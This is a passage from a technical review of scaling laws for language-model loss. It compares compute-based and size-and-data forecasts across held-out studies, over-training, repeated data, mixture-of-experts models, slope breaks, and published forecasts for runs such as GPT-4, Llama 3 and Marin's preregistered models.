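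This is the strongest case for the two-variable law, because a compute-optimal law would have failed badly here. According to the fitted constants, the optimal model for the largest run's compute would have about 200,000 parameters, train on trillions of jets, and reach a loss of about 0.59. The dataset had only about a billion jets, and the actual model, with 397 million parameters, reached a loss of 0.758, close to the 0.757 that L(N,D) predicted. The exact optimum is uncertain because the optimal model would be smaller than any used in the fit, but the large models were clearly far from it.

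The 1% figure is less impressive given how little the loss changed. It fell by 3.5%, from 0.786 for the smallest of the five models to 0.758 for the largest. Guessing the average of the five losses for every model would have given errors of at most 2.2%. The law predicted a fall of 0.024, about 13% less than the measured 0.028.

All five models also trained on 3 billion jets, so the data term, which made up about 95% of the predicted loss, was identical in every prediction. The runs in the fit used up to 1 billion jets, so the test extended the data only threefold, much less than the 113-fold increase in compute suggests.

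Uslu and colleagues could not determine the loss floor, which could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2 given their data. They also measured loss on the training data. Every jet was new to the model in the small runs, but the five large runs went through the dataset about 2.8 times, so their losses partly reflect jets the models had already seen. The exponent for data was only 0.06, compared with 0.28 in the published Chinchilla fit, so similar forecasts may be less accurate for text.

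### Choosing the small runs

The choice of small runs can decide which law forecasts better. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* explains why L(N,D) is unreliable at other ratios of tokens to parameters when all the fitted runs share one. If α and β are nearly equal, the size and data terms then shrink almost in step, and the fit can't tell how much of the loss belongs to each. The paper recommends merging them:

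L(N) = E + ψ/N^α.

At a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, L(N,D) is equivalent to a compute law, so a developer whose small runs all use the same ratio gains nothing reliable from L(N,D).

The researchers tested the effect of wider coverage with about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other used a grid in which model size and data varied independently. Across five text collections and four scaling laws, fits to the grid predicted the held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons and reduced the average root-mean-square error from 0.237 to 0.156. The comparisons are not independent, because they share the same training runs and differ partly in the random starting points of the fits.

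The grid had a smaller advantage on held-out runs that continued the narrow set's pattern of ratios, winning 72% of comparisons. The advantage disappeared in a similar test on ten public collections that include larger models, where well-spread subsets of runs beat narrower subsets of the same size only about half the time. Using a single ratio causes the same mathematical problem at any model size, but the benefit of a full grid over several ratios remains unproven for large models.

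The table compares the main held-out tests. The errors are for different quantities, so they can only rank laws within the same study.

| Study | Runs used in the fit | Distance to the held-out runs | Law | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skaling*, Farseer runs | Lower-compute runs at 14 ratios, from 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Roughly 10 times the compute, if evenly spaced | Compute, one law per ratio | 0.99% of loss |
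| | | | Additive L(N,D) | 2.34% of loss |
| | | | Linked L(N,D) | 0.60% of loss |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pythia checkpoints below a compute limit | About 100 times the compute | Compute | About 10% of negative log pass-at-k, for k = 1 and 100 |
| | | | Parameters and tokens | Similar |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | Models from 48 million parameters, up to 300 billion tokens | 1.7 times the next-largest model size | Additive L(N,D) | 0.0174 nats |
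| | | | Linked L(N,D) | 0.0056 nats |
| Uslu and colleagues | 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, particle jets | 5 to 113 times the compute | Additive L(N,D) | At most 0.66% of loss |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Compute, at 20 tokens per parameter | 2.0 percentage points of accuracy |

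## Experiments in which compute alone does not determine loss

Most of the held-out tests kept the training recipe fixed and trained on fresh text. A compute law depends on both conditions, as well as on a near-optimal division of compute between model size and data. Developers often depart from these conditions by over-training small models, repeating good text when they run short of it, or adopting architectures that use only part of the model for each token.

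### Over-training

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They plotted reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes. Models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters fell on a straight line, and the lines for different ratios were nearly parallel. Over-training changed the constant k in the compute law but hardly affected the exponent.

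The size-and-data law predicts this pattern if its two exponents are equal. Let M = D/N be the number of tokens per parameter. Since C = 6ND, N is the square root of C/(6M) and D is the square root of CM/6. Substituting these into L(N,D) gives

L(C,M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)/C^η,

where η = α/2, a = 6^η A and b = 6^η B. The first term in the brackets grows with M because the model gets smaller, and the second shrinks because the model sees more text. With η near 0.18, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with 32 times the best ratio has a reducible loss about 20% above the minimum.

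To test the formula, Gadre and colleagues fitted its four constants to five runs, which together used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Four of the runs trained models of up to 411 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. The fifth trained an 11-million-parameter model on 320 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the losses of two larger runs. One trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens (640 per parameter), and the other trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens (20 per parameter). Each used roughly 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the measured loss.

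The refitted Chinchilla constants give an idea of how the simpler laws would have done on the 1.4-billion-parameter run. The constants were fitted to different text, so only the differences between the predicted losses are meaningful.

| Law | Forecast for 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Size-and-data law | 2.22 |
| Compute law, fitted to compute-optimal runs | 2.16 |
| Size law, fitted to runs with 20 tokens per parameter | 2.45 |

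The compute law forecasts too low a loss because it assumes a larger, better-proportioned model. The size law forecasts too high a loss because it assumes 28 billion training tokens instead of 900 billion, and its error is more than three times the compute law's. Adding the ratio M to the compute law or D to the size law corrects the forecast, and either way the result is a form of L(N,D).

Gadre and colleagues had to select their small runs carefully. They searched 435 configurations for good small models and discarded a group of models, trained with between 5.2 × 10¹⁶ and 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, whose losses fell below the general trend. Their scaling law was unreliable for models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter. It also often failed to predict loss on code for models trained on filtered English web text, although it worked for German.

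### Repeated text

The formula C = 6ND counts every token that the model processes, whether or not it has seen the token before. A second pass over the same text costs as much as the first but teaches the model less. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues built this into the Chinchilla law by giving repeated tokens a declining value. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, generalised their law. For a corpus of D different tokens and r extra passes over it, the data term becomes B/D_eff^β, where

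D_eff = D × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−r/R*))].

D_eff is the amount of new text that would have been as useful as the training data, including repeats. The first repeated tokens are worth almost as much as new ones. After r extra passes, another repeated token is worth e^(−r/R*) of a new one. All the repeated tokens together can never be worth more than R* times the original corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues treated R* as a constant.

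To see how this affects the compute law, suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens and trains a 5-billion-parameter model on them for more and more passes. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla constants and an illustrative R* of 4.

| Passes | Compute (FLOP) | Compute law | Same model, all text fresh | Same model, text repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 2.14 | 2.15 |
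| 16 | 4.8 × 10²² | 2.06 | 2.09 | 2.13 |
| 64 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 2.01 | 2.06 | 2.13 |

By 64 passes over the same data, the compute law's forecast is 0.12 nats too low. Over-training accounts for 0.05 or 0.06 nats of this error, and repetition accounts for the rest. The ordinary size-and-data law also forecasts too low a loss if the forecaster enters the number of tokens processed, because it counts repeated tokens as new. Both laws lack a variable for the number of distinct tokens.

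Qin and colleagues found that R* falls as models grow and as the number of fresh tokens per parameter rises. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, with up to 120 billion further tokens that were either repeated or paraphrased by another model. At 20 tokens per parameter, R* for repetition, calculated from their fitted constants, is about 14 for a 30-million-parameter model and 4 for a 600-million-parameter one. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters gives about 1.5. A forecaster who measured the value of repetition on small models would therefore overestimate it for a large one.

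This trend is less certain than the basic mechanism. The fitted law's typical error on repeated-data runs was about 3.5% of the loss, much larger than the errors in most of the held-out tests. Qin and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis of linear regression in which larger models benefit more from repeated data, the opposite of what they observed.

In a saturating formula, extra passes over the data also never raise the loss. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that they can. They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. With the usual settings, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell over the first passes and then rose as the model overfitted. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher loss than a 600-million-parameter one. Muennighoff and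 colleagues had also seen such runs, but removed most of them before fitting their law. No compute law of the usual form can describe these runs, because under such a law more compute always lowers the loss.

Stronger regularization restored a smooth curve. Weight decay is a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so limits overfitting. For the largest models, Kim and colleagues needed about 30 times the standard value. After they tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes, the loss followed

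L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. This is a size law for one fixed corpus, and its floor of 3.43 nats includes the loss from having so little text. They fitted its three constants to only four model sizes, though the floor varied by no more than 0.02 nats across three random seeds.

Kim and colleagues found that the loss floor also depended on how they spent the compute. Instead of enlarging one model, they trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their outputs. Three such models together achieved a lower loss than the 3.43 nats predicted for a single model of unlimited size. With settings chosen for large groups of models, the estimated floor was 3.27 nats. Two developers with the same text and the same very large compute budget could therefore reach losses 0.16 nats apart by using different training methods.

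In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional loss–compute curve on training mixtures with repeated text. They sorted a large web corpus into six bands by quality and drew more heavily on the better ones. In their highest-quality mixture, 80% of the training tokens came from the best 5% of the corpus, so the model saw that text about 16 times. They fitted the curve to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and extended it to models of up to 7 billion. The extended curve underestimated the loss, and the error grew with compute. They report that such curves worked well without repetition.

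The mixture set the number of repetitions, so the larger runs did not repeat their text more often than the small ones. Even with this constant repetition rate, the compute law did not extrapolate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to returns that diminish differently at different scales. Of two 850-million-parameter models they compared, the one with more repetition kept pace early in training, then improved more slowly and finished with a higher loss.

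Their remedy was to replace compute with an estimate of the information learned from each quality band:

information = f × U × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K)).

Here U is the number of different tokens drawn from the band, R is the average number of times the model sees them, K is the total number of training tokens, f is higher for better text, and λ increases with model size. They added up the bands and fitted a power law to the total. On larger models and new mixtures, its predictions were off by 0.15% on average and by 0.96% at most.

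These errors are not directly comparable with the others, because the "loss" in *InfoLaw* is an average perplexity that Liu and colleagues calculated from accuracy on five benchmarks. Predictions with small percentage errors can also distinguish between mixtures less well than those errors suggest. Across 25 new mixtures at one model size, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.76.

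### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward network in most or all layers. A router selects a few experts for each token. The model's total parameters are all its weights, and its active parameters are the ones that process any one token. Training compute depends on the active parameters rather than the total, so C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D.

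A size law is hard to apply to mixture-of-experts models because neither the total nor the active parameter count behaves like the N of a dense model. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion total parameters and 2.8 billion active ones but performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. A size law fitted to dense models would forecast too high a loss from the active count and too low a loss from the total. Using training compute as the variable avoids this ambiguity.

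But compute alone does not determine the loss of these models either. Tian and colleagues at Ant Group trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they kept the compute per token fixed and varied the total number of experts, so that the share used for each token ranged from 100% down to 0.8%. At every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the loss fell as the share fell. They therefore fitted a separate law relating loss to compute for each architecture.

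They also tested a prediction on a larger model. According to their fitted formula, a model with about 3% of its experts active should need less than a seventh of a dense model's compute to reach the same loss at 10²² FLOP. They trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. A compute law fitted to dense models would have forecast too high a loss for the sparse model.

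Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, added sparsity to the size-and-data law. In their version, N is the total parameter count and S is the share of experts that are inactive for each token:

L(N,D,S) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/[(1−S)^δ N^γ].

The fit excluded all models with 98% sparsity, which were used to check it. At a fixed compute budget, sparser models had a larger optimal number of total parameters, a smaller optimal number of active parameters and a lower loss. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so a model can train on more text within the same budget.

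Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found the same pattern in models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. They had to add another variable, the number of narrower experts into which each dense layer is split, because the constants changed substantially with it. They held out the runs with the most active parameters, and the typical error on those runs was 0.008 nats.

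Their constants show how much sparsity changes the compute law. For experts a quarter as wide as the dense layer, the best loss at 10²¹ FLOP is 1.84 nats if half the parameters are active and 1.72 if 5% are. Reaching 1.72 with half the parameters active would take nearly four times as much compute. A compute law is therefore reliable only if the small runs and the large run have the same sparsity. If the large run is sparser, the forecast loss will usually be too high.

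Studies disagree on whether sparsity changes only the level of the compute law or also its slope. Abnar and colleagues saw no significant change in the effect of sparsity as compute budgets grew. Tian and colleagues' constants imply that the compute saving from a design with 3% of experts active rises from about 4.5-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP to 7-fold at 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁶. In Sarkar and colleagues' law, sparsity's loss advantage instead shrinks from 0.12 nats at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.02 at 10²⁶, because sparsity also raises the loss floor.

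None of these studies trained a language model anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOP. Sarkar and colleagues also warn that their data determine most of the constants only in combination, which makes extrapolating to that scale especially doubtful. In theory, adding experts could simply shift the level of the loss. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which it mainly changes a law's constants and leaves its exponents alone. Until larger experiments settle the matter, a forecaster can avoid the problem by fitting the compute law to small models with the same sparsity as the planned model.

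*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that mixture-of-experts models perform best at an intermediate level of sparsity, with about seven active experts in typical settings. Abnar and colleagues also found an optimal level of sparsity when they fixed the total number of parameters, as a developer with limited memory might have to.

Hardware also limits the loss a model can reach in a fixed time. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that 32 GPUs could not complete a run of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in five days if sparsity exceeded 96%, because training very sparse models requires more time to move data between GPUs. On the same hardware, a less sparse model would reach a loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest one in five days. A developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours therefore needs to predict how much useful compute each design will get from them before using any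 law that predicts loss from compute.

### Changes of slope

Even with a fixed recipe and plenty of fresh text, the slope itself may change at some scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation for curves of this kind. With one change of slope, or break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f).

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, and x can be compute, model size or data. The constant a is the floor. The break is at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. Well below d, the factor in square brackets is almost 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. Each further break adds another factor of the same form.

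Caballero and colleagues compared this equation with four simpler ones on a public collection of scaling data. The equation extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. However, performance on most of these tasks was measured by error rate on a particular problem, which is more prone to sudden improvement than loss is. The collection also included data on how the loss of five language models changed with the amount of training data. On these, a power law with no floor had errors of 0.6% to 1.7%, while one with a floor had errors below 0.2%. Adding a break reduced the error further for four of the five, by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

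The equation can describe a break but cannot reliably predict one. For a sharp break with f = 0.1, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is only about 0.001 when x is half of d. With c₁ = 0.1, the break then changes the reducible loss by about one part in 100,000, far less than the noise between runs. Runs at that scale or below therefore contain almost no information about where the break is or how steep the curve will become. A gradual break is easier to detect. With f = 1 and the same c₁, the break would already have lowered the reducible loss by 4% at that point.

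Caballero and colleagues showed this limit with small transformers that learned to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. With noise-free simulated data, they still needed points up to about 415 examples.

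All three kinds of scaling law fail at an unforeseen break. The forecast is too high if the curve steepens and too low if it flattens. The extra constants c₁, d and f correct the fit once there are runs near or beyond the break. Before that, a forecaster can at best express the uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods return a single curve, and takes a Bayesian approach instead. A Bayesian forecast can include the possibility of a later break, but its range then depends on prior assumptions about how often breaks occur.

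A developer can predict some changes in the slope of the loss curve. For example, the curve flattens when training runs out of fresh text, and the developer knows the size of the corpus before training starts. The developer has no such advance information about a break caused by the way the model learns, and more small runs, however precise, may not reveal it.

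## Forecasts made before large training runs

A developer planning a large run usually first chooses the training recipe and a rule for the number of tokens per parameter. If the small runs used for the forecast follow the same recipe and rule, loss depends on a single input, and the developer can extrapolate it to the planned run. Most developers use compute as that input, because they know their compute budget in advance.

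Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a family of mixture-of-experts models in which the number of layers determines nearly everything else. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. At every size, each expert layer sends a token to 8 of its 512 experts. Microsoft AI trains a "scaling ladder" of several sizes, all with the same number of tokens per active parameter, and fits their losses with a compute law that includes a floor.

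Engineers use this curve to convert losses into compute. They train each proposed design at several sizes and calculate how much compute the existing design would need to reach the same loss. One design with experts in every layer, instead of every other layer, scored 0.94, meaning that the existing design could reach the same loss with 6% less compute. The existing design would also need 27% less training time, and Microsoft AI kept it.

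Microsoft AI ran most architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, near the compute-optimal ratio. The final model had 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase, or about 865 per active parameter, so it was not on the ladder used for most of these tests. If the best ratio is 150 and the exponents are like those of the refitted Chinchilla law, the final model's reducible loss would be about 5% above the ladder's curve. To forecast that loss from compute, a developer would need a ladder trained at the same high ratio.

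### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 extended the 2020 compute trend by two orders of magnitude. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, plotted loss against compute throughout training for the eight GPT-3 models and six smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. They left embeddings out of both the parameter and compute counts. The lower edge of the curves stayed close to a power law with no floor,

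L(C) = 2.57/C^0.048,

with C in PF-days. They saw at most a slight departure from the trend, but gave no figure for the error.

GPT-3 used about 3,650 PF-days, for which this curve gives 1.73 nats. The 2020 size law gives a lower loss of 1.60 for a model with 175 billion parameters because it describes training to convergence. GPT-3 was a suitable case for the compute law because it was trained on about as many tokens as the token rule of the time gave for that budget, roughly 300 billion. However, the exponent on the plot differs slightly from the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues had published four months earlier, so the comparison was a looser test than a forecast with constants fixed in advance.

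OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test. OpenAI fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where b is negative and c is the floor, to models that used the same training methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data.

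The floor matters much more over this distance than it did for GPT-3. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the refitted Chinchilla law is exactly true, and a forecaster draws a straight line on logarithmic axes through the compute-optimal losses at 2 × 10¹⁹ and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line would give a loss of 1.45 nats, while the true loss would be 1.90.

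OpenAI reported that its curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", and its plot shows GPT-4 on the curve, but it gave no figure for the error. It also did not disclose the model's size or training compute, and the plot's compute axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what a size-and-data law would have predicted.

OpenAI made a second forecast for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It assumed that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of compute, and recorded its predictions before training finished. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published plot shows an accurate forecast for one group. The forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than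 predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI did this work because a run as large as GPT-4 is too expensive to tune extensively. The forecast therefore also tested whether settings from small models carried over to a much larger one. A loss well above the curve could mean that the learning rate was wrong or the code had a bug, even if the scaling law was sound.

### Gopher's departure from the size trend

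DeepMind's report on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), shows a clear failure to predict loss from model size. When loss is plotted against non-embedding parameters on logarithmic axes, models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lie close to a straight line, but Gopher, with 280 billion, departs noticeably from it. The trend held for PG-19, a collection of books, but was far off for many other datasets. The report suggests that either Gopher had too little training or the power law fails at this scale.

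The Chinchilla results support the first explanation, though a loss floor would also bend the trend. The Gopher models were all trained on 300 billion tokens. For that amount of text, the Chinchilla law with refitted constants gives a loss of 2.00 nats at 280 billion parameters, while a straight line through the law's losses at 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters gives 1.79.

As with the final losses of the GPT-3 family, plotting against compute instead of model size would not have helped. Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by using the lower edge of the training curves. The points for small models on that edge come from early in training, so the amount of text grows with model size.

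### DeepSeek LLM and Llama 3

In its 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced the parameter count with M, the number of operations the model performs for each token. Training compute is then C = MD, where D is the number of training tokens. M includes attention, which 6N omits, and leaves out the vocabulary layers. M and 6N differ most for small models, where a counting error can change the slope of the fitted curve. DeepSeek reported that its compute law, fitted to runs with about a thousandth of the compute, predicted the losses of models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters well.

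Meta used compute-optimal fits mainly to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. In the experiments that Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, the team trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. They located the compute-optimal model at each budget with a fitted parabola, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done. The number of tokens for these models followed

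D = 0.29 × C^0.53.

Meta extrapolated this rule to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest budget in the fit. The extrapolation suggested training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

The constants as printed give only 10.5 trillion tokens at that budget. With the coefficient kept at 0.29, reaching 16.55 trillion takes an exponent of about 0.538, so a change of less than 0.01 in the exponent raises the recommended token count by almost 60%. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the predicted losses for the two token counts differ by only about 0.001 nats at that budget.

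Meta saw the same insensitivity in its experiments, where the curves became flatter around the minimum as budgets grew. Under the additive law, a given misallocation raises the reducible loss by the same percentage at every budget, but the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. Under the refitted constants, it falls from about 1.1 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 0.33 at 10²², so the same misallocation adds less than a third as much loss at the larger budget.

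Meta also forecast benchmark performance in two stages. It first related training compute to the loss on correct answers, using only the small compute-optimal models. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to cover higher scores. Llama 2 used different data and a different tokenizer, so the second curve was not based on a single training recipe. For ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was slightly below the final model's accuracy. The error was smaller than those Krajewski and colleagues found for two-stage forecasts, but Meta illustrated its method on only one benchmark.

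### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model and described it in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) as a step forward in scaling up pre-training. In *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, whether the returns from more compute and data were starting to diminish. Chen replied that OpenAI was "seeing the same returns". He said OpenAI had projected the model's performance from all its earlier models, and GPT-4.5 matched the projection for the next order of magnitude. Chen did not give a predicted or measured loss.

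OpenAI's fuller account is a recorded conversation among people who worked on the model. In excerpts published in *GPT 4.5*, they describe predictable test loss as one of the two defining features of GPT models. Internal code was still their best test text because it was not public. If a test resembles the training data, a change that only improves memorization can look like a real improvement. They also say that OpenAI treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase in scale, so a half-step is about tenfold. A tenfold increase is a short extrapolation if GPT-4 was among the models used to fit the forecast.

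Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the same conversation, describes a run that was a poor test of a fixed scaling law. The team began preparing about a year before training, with trial runs and studies of whether each improvement persisted at larger scale. Some components scaled in ways the team had not expected. The team also changed the training during the run, and some changes helped more than expected. A forecast made at the start could not have included those gains.

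OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team reported that data had begun to limit some parts of training more than compute did. A compute law fitted to small runs with plenty of fresh text would tend to forecast too low a loss when data is scarce. Improvements made during the run would tend to make the forecast too high. Without published figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4.5 matched its projection because the law was accurate or because these two errors offset each other.

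*GPT 4.5* nevertheless treats the model as strong evidence against scaling laws, because its benefits did not justify its high running cost. This objection concerns the value of a lower loss, and would apply even if the loss had matched the forecast exactly.

### Marin's preregistered forecasts

A developer can make a forecast much more convincing by publishing it before the result is known. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, reported two such forecasts in 2026.

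One forecast concerned Delphi, a series of models with a fixed recipe that turns any compute budget into a model configuration. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, describes a forecast for a run of 10²³ FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. Marin made the forecast from runs that used about 300 times less compute, and it was within 0.2% of the final loss. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a 0.2% error in loss at 10²³ FLOP corresponds to a difference of about 11% in compute.

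Marin's forecast is the strongest published result for predicting a large language model's loss from compute. Marin designed its training recipe to keep small and large runs comparable. The optimizer holds the magnitude of each weight matrix constant, so weight decay doesn't need tuning, and a formula lowers the learning rate as the number of training tokens grows. The fixed-budget experiments also included models far from the best ratio of tokens to parameters, such as one with 6.7 billion parameters trained on only 7 billion tokens.

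The result applies to compute-optimal training with one recipe. Marin notes that a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller, over-trained model. The forecast also extrapolated less far than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, and the large run used only about a third of GPT-3's compute.

A forecast can be fitted to small runs, but the largest of those runs still needs enough compute. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies similar curves to midtraining, a later stage of training on a different mixture of text. Readers can remove the largest runs from the fit and compare its predictions with held-out runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. The predictions get worse when the fit includes only runs up to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the fit breaks down when that limit is much lower.

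Marin's other forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion total parameters and 16 billion active ones, again using 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before launch and that the finished run had a lower loss. This was a good result for the model, but it was still a forecasting error. A developer who had kept the prediction private could have presented the same result as just a successful run.

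### Finnveden's later extrapolations

Finnveden's series *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used scaling laws to forecast benchmark scores. It began in 2020 with projections based on L(N,D), and Finnveden added Google's PaLM in 2022 and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023. The graphs relate scores to estimated loss, and a scaling law converts that loss into the compute needed to reach it.

In the 2023 update, Finnveden replaced the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues with the Chinchilla law. Even before Finnveden added new models, this change led to a forecast of faster progress, because a given loss takes less compute under the Chinchilla law. The expected date of a given benchmark score could therefore become earlier even if the curves linking loss to scores stayed much the same.

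Checking these forecasts required several estimates. Finnveden used leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens for PaLM 2. For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch AI's compute estimate and assumed the run was as good as a compute-optimal one. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the series. GPT-4 scored above the trend on ARC Challenge, matched it on HellaSwag (a test about everyday events), and fell below it on WinoGrande (a test of pronouns) and DROP (which combines reading with arithmetic).

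GPT-4's average was on trend. Finnveden had expected it to be somewhat better, because newer algorithms and fine-tuning should have helped, and so thought the model might be slightly below trend after accounting for these improvements. But the comparison used only four benchmarks, and GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score on several of them. The models' positions on the horizontal axis were also uncertain. For the GPT-3 models, two ways of estimating the equivalent Chinchilla compute differed by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. The comparison therefore tested the compute estimates, the loss law and the benchmark curves together, and could not isolate an error in any one of them.

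### Selective reporting and the missing comparison

The main forecasts differ widely in how much an outsider can check.

| Run | Input to the forecast | Distance beyond the fitted runs | Published result | Recorded beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Compute, no floor | About 100 times the compute of earlier work | Small deviations, no error figure | An earlier version of the law was public |
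| Gopher | Model size, no floor | 39 times the parameters | Clear departure from the trend | No record reported |
| GPT-4 | Compute, with a floor | At least 10,000 times the compute | High accuracy, no error figure | Yes, shortly after the run began |
| DeepSeek LLM | Compute, from operations per token | About 1,000 times the compute | Good match | No record reported |
| Llama 3 405B | Compute, then loss on correct answers | 3,800 times the compute | Accuracy forecast slightly too low | No record reported |
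| GPT-4.5 | Earlier models, law not given | About 10 times GPT-4 | Matched the projection, no figures | No public record |
| Delphi | Compute, with a fixed recipe | About 300 times the compute | Within 0.2% of loss | Yes, publicly |
| Marin mixture-of-experts | Scaling-law forecast for a planned run | Not stated | Final loss below the forecast of 2.252 | Yes, publicly |

Developers have more reason to publish a successful forecast than a failed one, which can make forecasting methods look more accurate than they are. Suppose that forecast errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2% of the loss, and developers publish only forecasts that are within 1%. They would publish about 38% of their forecasts, with a typical error of about 0.6%. Some misses are published, as with Gopher, but nobody knows how many others are not.

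Forecasts can also influence the runs they predict. If the loss rises above the expected curve, engineers look for a fault and may restart the run. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops its large runs, analyses them and starts them again. This is a good use of a forecast, but a close match is then weaker evidence for the law, because engineers repair some of the runs that would have missed the forecast.

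Few reports compare a forecast from compute with one from model size and data, L(N,D), and the largest run is often a poor test because both laws can give nearly the same loss. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, both give 1.89 nats for Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model because it is close to compute-optimal. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the compute law gives 1.97 nats and the size-and-data law gives 2.02. These constants were fitted to losses on DeepMind's text, so they cannot predict Meta's actual losses, but repeating the comparison with constants fitted to Meta's own small runs could show which law forecasts better.

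## Published loss records across model generations

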